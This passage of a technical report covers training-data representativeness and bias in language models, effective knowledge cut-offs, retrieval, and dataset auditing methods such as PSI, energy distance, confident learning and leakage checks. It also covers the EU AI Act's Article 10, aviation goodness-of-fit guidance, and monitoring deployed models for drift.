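*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect with standard German containing artificial errors. Models associated the dialect text more strongly with traits such as "careless" and "rural", so unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain how they treat dialect.

### Whose opinions models reproduce

A company that uses a language model in place of a survey needs the model to represent a particular population's opinions. Web text is a poor sample of those opinions because people who write a lot online differ from people who don't. Collecting more of the same text may not help, as Meng's identity shows.

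In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the opinions in training text with those in models' answers. They used OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose training data are public. The models responded 2,160 times, with varied prompt wording, to each of 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Their answers mostly favoured more social welfare and environmental protection and opposed restrictive financial policy. OLMo's and Falcon's answers also opposed restrictive migration policy, while Pythia's slightly favoured it.

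Ceron and colleagues classified 3.84% of sampled documents from OLMo's main pretraining data as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. The evidence that each model got its opinions from its own data is weaker than this figure suggests, because the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's answers would probably also match a dataset that its developer never used. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not establish causation.

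Their study compares models with documents, but a claim about representing people needs a survey of people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each country. The survey lets researchers compare a model with specific populations, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns that it grew out of a European project and that its questions reflect Western assumptions. A model could match Indonesians' answers and still misrepresent what matters to them.

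A model also needs to capture how opinions vary within a population, not just the average opinion. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared models' predictions of human perspectives before and after post-training. Post-training made the predictions more biased and much less varied, with a 16-fold drop in variance in one case. The paper calls this evidence soft because it did not vary the stages of training independently.

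### Stated and effective cut-offs

Developers usually publish a training cut-off, the date at which a model's training data end, but this date can have more than one meaning. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cut-off, which is the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version:

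perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the i-th word given the words before it, and n is the number of words. In practice, models work with pieces of words. A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means a closer match, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cut-off.

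Training a language model on a newer web crawl doesn't guarantee that its knowledge is newer. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia was mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Other websites had copied these pages, web crawls kept collecting the copies, and software for removing duplicates missed those with small differences. Models trained on another dataset, the Pile, matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia closely because the dataset included that copy three times. When researchers removed the repeats, the effective cut-off moved earlier.

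Cheng's method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which commercial developers often withhold. Researchers can instead ask the model about dated events and look for a fall in accuracy. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. For each model, they fitted a curve in which accuracy starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and then stays at a low level. They place the boundary at the first month of the low level.

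| Model | Stated cut-off | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The agreement for Claude Haiku 5.5 offers limited reassurance because the boundary marks the end of a decline in accuracy that began in October 2025, eight months before the stated cut-off. The boundary also varied by subject: March 2026 for movements of whole markets, June for news about industries and August for economic policy. Google likewise gives a cut-off of January 2025 for some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's subjects, more than a year before the main date.

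Other definitions give different results. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models only a date, asked which way the market moved, and set each model's effective cut-off at the last month in which it recalled an outcome in more than 10% of attempts. For five of the seven models with a published cut-off, the measured date was earlier than the published one. GPT-5.5's measured date was June 2025, six months before its stated cut-off, whereas Li and colleagues' boundaries for newer OpenAI models come after the stated dates. The studies tested different models on different questions, and a model can lose one kind of fact while it still answers others above its low level. An effective cut-off therefore depends on the subject and the measure, much as validity depends on the use.

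### Why recent facts fade before the cut-off

Facts from shortly before the training cut-off are in the training data, but few people had written about them by then. Like a small minority group in a random sample, they are included in proportion but appear too rarely for the model to learn them well.

Several kinds of knowledge show this pattern. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on medical guidelines and found that accuracy declined roughly linearly as the guidelines became newer, with no sharp drop at the cut-off. *KoAGE* (2026) found that accuracy on new Korean words rose by 3.5 points for each year a word had existed before the cut-off, even after controlling for its frequency in a large text corpus. That corpus only approximates the models' training data, so the remaining effect of age may still reflect how often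 the models saw each word.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) tested the same idea on programming libraries. Models did worse on recent versions of functions that had changed, but equally well on old and new versions of functions that had stayed the same. Larger Qwen3.5 models started from a higher level, but the performance of all three sizes declined at almost the same rate.

Accuracy can fall sharply after the boundary. Li and colleagues asked four models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies, counting answers within 5 cents or 10% as correct. They also asked Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, the same questions to check whether the later ones were simply harder.

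| Model | Before the decline | After the boundary | Change relative to the older model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 31% | −47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 25% | −16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40% | 30% | −1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | 14% | −3 |

Most of Sol's loss came from missing knowledge. Haiku's accuracy fell by about 11 points, but the older model's fell by 10 on the same questions, so nearly all of Haiku's loss could be due to harder questions.

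Knowledge of past events also makes some tests too easy. Li and colleagues asked the same four models to rank 30 American stocks and funds by their return over the coming month, using only data from before that month. On a correlation scale from −1 to 1, the models' average advantage over the older model fell by 0.33 after the boundary. The models had probably drawn on text about what happened next, the same kind of leak as in the bicycle-hire data. In a Chinese version of the test, the fall was small and not statistically significant, and most models had only three months of data after the boundary. Even so, a developer who tests a language model's forecasts on past dates should use dates after the model's measured boundary.

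### What retrieval can repair

The usual remedy for stale knowledge is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a set of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Retrieval supplies facts without changing the model, so it can cover an event on the day it happens. But it involves several steps, and a failure at any of them can lead to a wrong answer. If a model runs a search for 90% of the questions that need current information, finds the right page in 90% of those searches and uses the page correctly 90% of the time, it will answer only 73% of those questions correctly from its searches.

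The first step is difficult because many questions don't look time-sensitive. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model cited outdated American standards and didn't mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. Pęzik and colleagues also warn that a search may return incomplete results.

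Jia tested models without web access, as did Li and colleagues, so their results show the size of the problem but not how much of it search would fix. Li and colleagues also gave models companies' recent accounts and asked for earnings forecasts. Errors grew in the later period, but not significantly more than the older model's did. This is consistent with models using supplied documents about equally well on either side of the boundary, although forecasting is a different task from looking up a known result.

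Retrieval is better at supplying missing facts than at making up for poor coverage of a language. In *Lost in the Request*, dialect lowered the email agents' performance even when the software had retrieved the right evidence.

Developers can also continue pretraining on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tried this on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on events later than all the added text. Scores improved for five of the six, but by an average of only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites work from 2021 showing that scale alone did not stop models from degrading on later text, and work from 2022 in which continued pretraining recovered only part of the loss.

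### Bias from pretraining and from human raters

Pretraining text can carry its writers' prejudices, and post-training can add others. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' preferences are proxy labels for answer quality, so the labels will have systematic errors if the raters share a taste or prejudice. *DiaLLM* (2026), for example, cites evidence that reward models steer answers towards White Mainstream English.

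Reward models learn from their pretrained base models as well as from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. Each reward model then scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. The original pretrained models differed in the same way.

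The raters' choices were identical, so they can't explain this difference. About 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but the same number did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen. The experiment used small models and one-word answers, so it doesn't show how much such differences affect longer answers from current commercial models.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias. They asked seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5 was about neutral towards China, with log-odds of −0.15, equivalent to taking its side 46% of the time. Afterwards the log-odds were 2.91, equivalent to 95%. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their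 developer's country or region, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

This comparison shows that post-training changed the answers. It does not show that human raters caused the change, despite the paper's title, because post-training also includes example answers and the developer's own rules about what to say. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the pretrained models may have had biases their questions did not reveal. That could help reconcile their result with that of Ceron and colleagues, who found political leanings in most pretrained models. The two studies also covered different subjects, and a collection of web text can lean left on welfare without favouring any country in a border dispute.

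*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias after successive stages of training. Total bias was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after training on tasks with checkable answers. The part it classes as deep was 9.8% after pretraining and stayed near that level, so the later stages mostly added shallow bias. Human preferences can't directly account for the last increase, because that stage rewards answers that a program can verify.

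Post-training can also hide a bias from the most obvious test. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research from 2024 in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated a person's race, but substantial prejudice when the person's African American English implied it. The contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which post-trained models favoured Black and female job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker in pretrained models. An employer who tested only for the effect of stated race could therefore miss bias based on dialect or disability.

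## Auditing a dataset before a model is deployed

A dataset audit checks whether data are good enough for a particular use before anyone relies on a model built from them. Auditors define the target population and trace where the records came from. They then compare the records with a reference sample, count the people in each subgroup, inspect the labels and look for leakage, in which information from the test cases enters training. Finally, they test the finished model at another site and in a later period. Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, auditors can't choose a reference sample until they know the target population.

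A high performance score can't replace an audit of the data. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common practice of treating good model performance as proof of good data. Performance also depends on the type of model and its settings, and a model can score well by exploiting a flaw in the data. Adding rare or difficult cases can lower the score while making the model more useful to doctors.

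### Naming the population and tracing the records

A useful description of the target population specifies who the people are, where and when the model will be used, and what decision it will inform. For example, a model might be used in 2027 to help decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first among adults who come to the emergency department of a Spanish district hospital with a cough. An auditor can judge whether any given record fits that description, whereas "adults with a cough" is too vague.

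Researchers often fail to define the target population. An appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for scientific studies that use machine learning, collects reviews of published papers. In one review, only 9 of 32 quantitative papers from a leading sociology journal gave enough information to identify the target population confidently. In another, 33 of 49 long-term studies of stroke defined theirs. Even a precise description can't stop a hospital from later running a model on children, or using it to decide who goes home, when it was designed for neither.

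To trace the records, an auditor finds out who collected them, why and with what instruments, and who dropped out at each stage. If 50,000 people came to a hospital with a cough, 20,000 had an X-ray and 12,000 of those X-rays have a usable diagnosis, the auditor needs to know why the other 38,000 people are missing. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Big Data to Fast Data* that ISO 8800, a standard for road vehicles, lists ageing, reuse and bias as the main limits on a dataset's suitability. Reuse is a problem when, for example, the new vehicle has different sensors from the one that recorded the data.

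This step relies on good records and provides little information about people who never entered the system. Only 1 of the 47 stroke studies in the review compared people who agreed to take part with those who refused.

### Comparing one column at a time

A reference sample is a trusted sample of the target population, such as a census or last year's admissions at the hospital that will use the model. The population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit scores, measures how far a column of the dataset differs from it. The auditor divides the column into bins and calculates

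PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the dataset and of the reference sample that fall into bin i. Suppose half the patients in the dataset are under 60 and half are older, but the shares in the reference sample are 70% and 30%. Then

PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as a small change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as large. These limits don't account for sample size. With ten bins and 100 records in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 even if both samples come from the same population. With 10,000 records in each, the average is about 0.002. PSI also depends on how the bins are chosen, and a bin that is empty in one sample makes it infinite unless the auditor replaces the zero with a small number.

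Comparing a dataset with a reference sample can more easily show that the dataset is unrepresentative than that it is representative, as Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *One Task to Rule Them All*, a study of software that classifies internet traffic. If 90% of the connections on a network are shorter than 10 packets and a dataset contains only connections longer than 100, the dataset clearly doesn't represent the network. But if the lengths match, the connections may still differ in some other way. Akbari and colleagues add that the method assumes someone already has a trustworthy reference sample.

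Comparing inputs also can't detect concept shift, such as the one between West Virginia and Maryland.

### Testing all the columns together

Two datasets can have the same distribution in every column but no type of person in common. Suppose one is half old men and half young women, and the other is half old women and half young men. Both are 50% old and 50% female, so the population stability index (PSI) is zero for age and for sex. Finding the difference requires a multivariate test, which compares whole records.

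One such test uses the energy distance, which Gábor Székely and Maria Rizzo helped to develop. It compares the distances between records from different samples with the distances between records from the same sample:

energy distance = 2 × avg d(x, y) − avg d(x, x′) − avg d(y, y′)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two records, x and x′ are random records from the dataset, and y and y′ are random records from the reference sample. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, we code young as 0 and old as 1, and men as 0 and women as 1. Any person in one dataset differs from any person in the other on exactly one characteristic, so the average distance between the datasets is 1. Within each dataset, half of the pairs are identical and half differ on both characteristics and are √2 apart, so the average distance is about 0.71. The energy distance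 is 2 − 0.71 − 0.71, or about 0.59.

The auditor can test whether the distance could be due to chance by pooling the records, shuffling the labels that mark which sample each came from, and recalculating the distance, perhaps 999 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the difference is statistically significant at the usual level. The test doesn't show which columns are responsible. It also depends on the units, because income in dollars will outweigh age in years unless the auditor rescales them. A domain classifier can also test whether the samples differ, and it handles mixed units better if it uses decision trees.

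Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a difference matters. If women make up 50.0% of a million patients in the dataset and 50.2% of a million in the reference sample, the difference is highly significant (p is about 0.005), but the PSI is 0.00002 and the difference is unlikely to harm a model's performance. With 50 patients in each sample, shares of 50% and 66% are not significantly different (p is about 0.1), though a gap that large could matter a great deal. Two real populations nearly always differ at least slightly, and a test on a large enough sample will detect the difference. Auditors do better to decide in advance how large a difference they can tolerate, and then check that the sample is big enough to measure it.

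### Counting people in subgroups

Auditors count the people in each group and how many of them have the outcome, because a dataset that matches the population's proportions can still contain too few people from a small group. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 138 ill people. If 5% of a group is ill, the developer has to test about 2,800 of its members to find that many. Doing this for every combination of two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups takes about 3,300 ill people.

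Few developers have that many, so they have to choose which groups to check and can miss problems in the others. They also can't count groups that nobody recorded, such as people with darker skin in HAM10000.

### Finding mislabelled records

Confident learning is a method for finding records whose labels are probably wrong. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed it on the principle that a model trained on mostly correct labels will often disagree with the incorrect ones. It works as follows:

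1. Divide the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no record influences its own prediction.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the records with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag a record if the model's probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold.
4. Have people check the flagged records.

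Suppose the model gives X-rays labelled "pneumonia" an average pneumonia probability of 70%. If it gives an X-ray labelled "healthy" a pneumonia probability of 80%, that label is suspect. Each class has its own threshold because the model may be generally less confident about some classes than others.

In 2021 Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller applied the method to ten well-known test sets and paid people online to check the records it flagged. They estimated that, on average across the test sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The table shows six of the ten.

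| Test set | Contents | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.5% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the checkers saw only flagged records. They confirmed about half of the flags, so a developer who deleted every flagged record would throw away many correct ones.

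The method finds inconsistent labels but misses labels that are consistently wrong. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 20% of patients with an unusual symptom. The model learns that such patients have an 80% chance of being ill, and it flags the ones labelled "healthy". If doctors miss the disease in 90% of these patients, the model learns that they are almost certainly healthy. It then accepts the wrong labels and may flag the few correct ones, so changing the flagged labels would make the data worse.

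Having two people label each record has the same weakness, because two radiologists with the same training can make the same mistake. Confident learning would also detect no problem in the health-cost data, because every recorded cost was accurate. The only way to find such errors is to compare a sample of the labels with a better measurement, as researchers did when they checked oximeter readings against blood tests.

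### Looking for leakage

Leakage gives a model information that it won't have in deployment, as in the bicycle-hire data. A survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, cited in the REFORMS appendix, found that leakage affected hundreds of papers across 17 fields. A review of 24 papers on predicting premature birth found leakage in 21.

In 11 of those 24 papers, the cause was balancing the data before setting aside the test data. Premature births are uncommon, so researchers often balance the data by adding copies of these cases, or artificial cases resembling them. This is harmless after the test data has been set aside, but doing it earlier can put copies of one woman's record in both the training and test sets. When each premature birth appears five times and 80% of records go into training, 99.8% of the copies in the test set have at least one matching copy in the training set. The model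 can then score well by memorizing individual women's records.

Merging datasets can also put the same image or patient in both the training and test data. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of COVID-19 on chest images and described "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine several collections that may share images. Searching for duplicates before splitting the data, and then splitting by patient instead of by image, prevents most of this overlap. However, a search for exact copies will miss cropped or resized images, and splitting by patient can still separate the records of someone who has different identification numbers at two hospitals.

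A single column can also leak the outcome. If a pneumonia model is trained on records that include antibiotic prescriptions, it may learn that patients on antibiotics have pneumonia, although doctors prescribed the drugs because they had already diagnosed it. Auditors should find out when staff fill in each column and remove any filled in after the model would make its prediction. They should suspect any column that predicts the outcome almost perfectly, but they can miss several weaker leaks that act together.

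Shortcuts are harder to find than leaks because the information they rely on may also be available in deployment. Akbari and colleagues describe a team that tried to collect network traffic for malware detection without any shortcuts. The team trained a model, used software to see which features it relied on, compared these with what it should have learned, and went back to collect new data three times before they were satisfied. This method requires knowing what the model should learn. When nobody knows, as in identifying the website a person is visiting from encrypted traffic, Akbari and colleagues advise assuming that every dataset contains misleading features.

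### Testing at another site and in a later period

External and temporal validation can reveal problems that the earlier steps missed, because they measure the model's errors directly. Akbari and colleagues trained up to 19 classifiers to identify which online service a stream of encrypted traffic was going to. When they trained on one real network and tested on another, the best scored between 30% and 40%, even with plenty of labelled data. Published classifiers for similar tasks have reported accuracies of about 97% when the training and test data come from the same source. Akbari and colleagues designed their test to exclude changes over time, so differences between the networks were enough to cause low scores.

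A developer can separate the effects of place and time by testing on four sets of data: the original site in the original period, the original site later, a new site in the original period, and the new site later. If a model built in Barcelona on data from 2023 is tested only on data from Madrid in 2026, nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects the change of city or the three-year gap. The developer also has to finish the model before looking at the results, because choosing between models by their scores in Madrid makes the Madrid data part of the development data.

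According to a review in the REFORMS appendix, 86 of 152 papers on medical prediction models recommended using the model in clinical practice. Of those 86, 74 reported no external validation in the same paper.

A model's success at a second site is weak evidence that it will work at a third if the first two are both large teaching hospitals with similar patients and equipment. Testing at a second site also can't reveal labelling errors that both sites share, or show how the model's own predictions will change the data.

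### Documentation schemes and how completely people fill them in

Other people can check an audit only if somebody writes it down. Several schemes set out what to record:

- **Datasheets for datasets**, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are written answers to questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it.
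- **STANDING Together** is a set of 29 recommendations for health data. Eighteen are for people who document a dataset and 11 for people who use one. They concentrate on which groups of patients are missing or at risk of harm.
- **REFORMS** covers a whole scientific study, including the population to which its claims apply, leakage and the evidence that its results generalise.
- **METRIC** divides the quality of medical data into 26 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency.

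METRIC is the most quantitative of the four. In 2026 Becker and colleagues added a library of 60 metrics for 14 of its dimensions. Each metric has a card with its definition, requirements and pitfalls, and decision trees help users choose among the metrics. In the tree for accuracy, the first question is whether a ground truth exists, meaning a better measurement or at least a repeated one. If not, the tree leads to measures of random noise and of the smallest amount an instrument can detect, which can't reveal a device that consistently reads too low. The other 12 dimensions still depend mostly on judgement.

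A datasheet can record facts that no metric would capture, such as that a clinic sends its sickest patients elsewhere. But its answers are hard to compare between datasets, and an author who doesn't know about a problem won't mention it. STANDING Together is better at drawing attention to neglected groups, and REFORMS is the most useful of the four for finding errors in how a study tested its model.

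Dataset documentation is often incomplete. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined more than 7,000 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. A section that contains text may still be uninformative.

Reviews in the REFORMS appendix show which facts researchers tend to omit from papers on medical models.

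| Information | Papers reviewed | Share that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 152 on prediction models | 98% |
| Who was eligible | The same 152 | 69% |
| How researchers handled missing data | The same 152 | 29% |
| Patients' age | 164 on models trained on health records | 79% |
| Patients' gender | The same 164 | 76% |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | The same 164 | 36% |
| Patients' socioeconomic status | The same 164 | 8% |

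Nearly every paper named its data source, but far fewer gave the details needed to judge whom the data represent. The figures show why people wanted better documentation, but not whether the newer schemes have improved it, because most of these papers came out before those schemes. Reviewers also differ in what they count as complete. A second review of the same 152 papers used a looser standard and counted 63% as reporting how they handled missing data.

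### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will soon require companies to do much of this audit for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that are part of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It applies even to the test data of systems that involve no training. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must also:

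- document where the data came from and why people originally collected them
- state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs
- identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them

The duty to state assumptions could expose a bad proxy label, because a company that used cost as a proxy for illness would have to say so in writing. The quality requirements also apply to labels, according to Recital 67, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

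Article 10 gives no number or statistical test for "sufficiently representative". It relates the phrase to the system's intended purpose and requires appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. This standard is closest to representativeness as fitness for purpose, with some coverage of the relevant groups. It probably doesn't require a miniature of the population, and a provider may meet it by combining several datasets. The listed settings don't include time, and although a provider must manage how data are updated, the article sets no limit on their age.

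Article 10 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of the original 2 August 2026, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms both dates.

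Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells one unit before the rules apply can keep selling the same model afterwards. Yet the evidence on drift shows that a model can become less accurate even when its design stays the same.

The 2026 amendments also moved the rules on sensitive data to a new Article 4a and widened them. Auditors often need to know people's ethnicity or health to check for bias, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use it when strictly necessary, provided that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice and that they delete it afterwards. Companies that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI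 systems, may now do the same, but the article doesn't require them to look for bias.

Providers still lack an official method for showing that data are sufficiently representative. Following a harmonised European standard would give them a legal presumption of compliance, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, and it covered quality management. A draft standard on datasets, described by the German standards body DIN in *Artificial Intelligence*, is meant to define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport (2025), who led the group writing the draft, reported on its work in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. He was still asking for help with measures of bias. The group had not tried to standardise the rules on sensitive data, partly because it did not know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

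### Goodness of fit in aviation

Article 10 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, though the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines representativeness more narrowly. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The developer first specifies the system's operating conditions, such as the range of altitudes and speeds, and how often each value should occur. Data are representative if they follow that distribution. Completeness is a separate requirement that the data cover the relevant combinations of conditions.

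The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same dataset. A hiring dataset that deliberately includes extra people from a small minority might satisfy Article 10 but would not match the population's distribution. A dataset that matched that distribution exactly might contain too few members of the minority to satisfy Article 10.

EASA expects developers to use goodness-of-fit tests such as the chi-squared test, but sets no thresholds. The test statistic is

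χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Stefani and colleagues applied it to 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between aircraft. They chose a quantity that should be spread almost evenly, the time until the two aircraft are closest. The test rejected an even spread however many bins they used, because χ² grows with the number of rows. They therefore switched to Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size:

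V = √(χ² / n)

They report a V of 0.0013, far below the 0.1 they treat as the limit for an excellent match. The formula can't have produced that figure, because with 1.97 million rows it would imply a χ² of about 3, and a test with 100 bins rejects only above about 123. The published values seem to include an extra division by √99 (about 10). Without it, V would be about 0.013, still well below 0.1, so the conclusion about large samples holds.

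The apparent error matters more for the aircraft's relative altitude. Stefani and colleagues report a V of 0.17 for this variable, which they rate as "good". Their other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the target distribution and q the observed one. It came to 1.04, a "fail". Without the extra division, V would be about 1.7, also a fail, so the two measures probably agree.

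Even when the arithmetic is correct, the verdict depends on the measure. If a developer expects a 50–50 split and observes 70–30, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.09, which is "good" on Stefani and colleagues' scale, but V is 0.40, which is a "fail". The PSI is 0.17, which counts as moderate. Stefani and colleagues offer their limits as engineering guidance, and EASA has not adopted them.

A goodness-of-fit test also depends on the target distribution, which in this study came from expert assumptions. The altitude data filled about 90% of the bins but were mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread them widely between −2,800 and 2,800 feet. The test shows that the two distributions differ, but records of real flights would be needed to tell whether the simulation or the experts' assumption is closer to real encounters.

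## Detecting failure after deployment

Calculating a deployed model's error rate requires the true outcomes, which often arrive late or never. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within three years has to wait three years to check this month's predictions, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted. Monitoring software therefore often tracks the model's inputs and outputs, which are available immediately.

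Changes in a model's inputs are an unreliable sign of failure, because the inputs can change a lot without harming the model and can stay the same while p(y|x) changes. Suppose a hospital starts treating many patients with chest infections at home instead of admitting them. The same kinds of people still come to the emergency department with the same symptoms, so a model that predicts admissions receives the same inputs and makes the same predictions. More of those predictions are now wrong, but monitoring the inputs would not reveal this.

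### Large drift and rising accuracy

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, built a model whose accuracy held up while its inputs changed. The model uses information recorded on arrival to predict which emergency patients at a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, will need admission. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

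The patient's main complaint was the model's third most influential input. In 23 of the 24 quarters, its population stability index (PSI) relative to the training data was above 0.25, the usual threshold for a large change. The table compares the original model with one retrained every six months.

| | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023, never retrained | 2018–2023, retrained half-yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 83.0% | 85.9% |
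| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Average error in beds needed per day | 0.04 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

Accuracy and AUROC rose slightly even without retraining. A hospital that withdrew the model whenever PSI passed 0.25 would have withdrawn it almost immediately, even though it still distinguished well between patients with and without the outcome.

But the model got worse at forecasting beds. The forecast adds up the patients' predicted probabilities, so it depends on calibration, and calibration error roughly quadrupled. An error of 7.4 beds is about 12% of the 60 or so patients who needed admission each day. The figures for 2016 and 2017 make the model look better than it was because they come from the data used to build it, but the bed forecasts also got worse within the later period. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed this decline,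 and neither would monitoring PSI alone, which would have given the same alarm for six years.

Williams and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to covariate drift, but they didn't separate covariate drift from concept shift. A model that had learned p(y|x) exactly would stay calibrated even if the mix of patients changed, so either the hospital's admission decisions changed or the model had always been wrong about some kinds of patient who later became more common. Calibration was worst in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19, when both could have happened.

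How easily software can detect a change in the inputs is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a model to find diabetic eye disease in 130,486 retinal photographs. They changed the mix of patients and checked whether a domain classifier could detect it. With 500 training images and 500 test images, the classifier always detected a shift in image quality or in the share of patients with other eye conditions. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a shift in patients' sex 79% of the time. That shift would have done little harm, because the disease model found 66% of serious cases in both men and women.

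Even an easily detected shift may be good or bad, depending on how performance is measured. The model was less accurate for patients with other eye conditions than for everyone else (90% compared with 94%), but it found more of their serious cases (82% compared with 58%). For a screening programme whose main aim is to avoid missing disease, a shift towards such patients might be an improvement.

### Charts and tests that use true outcomes

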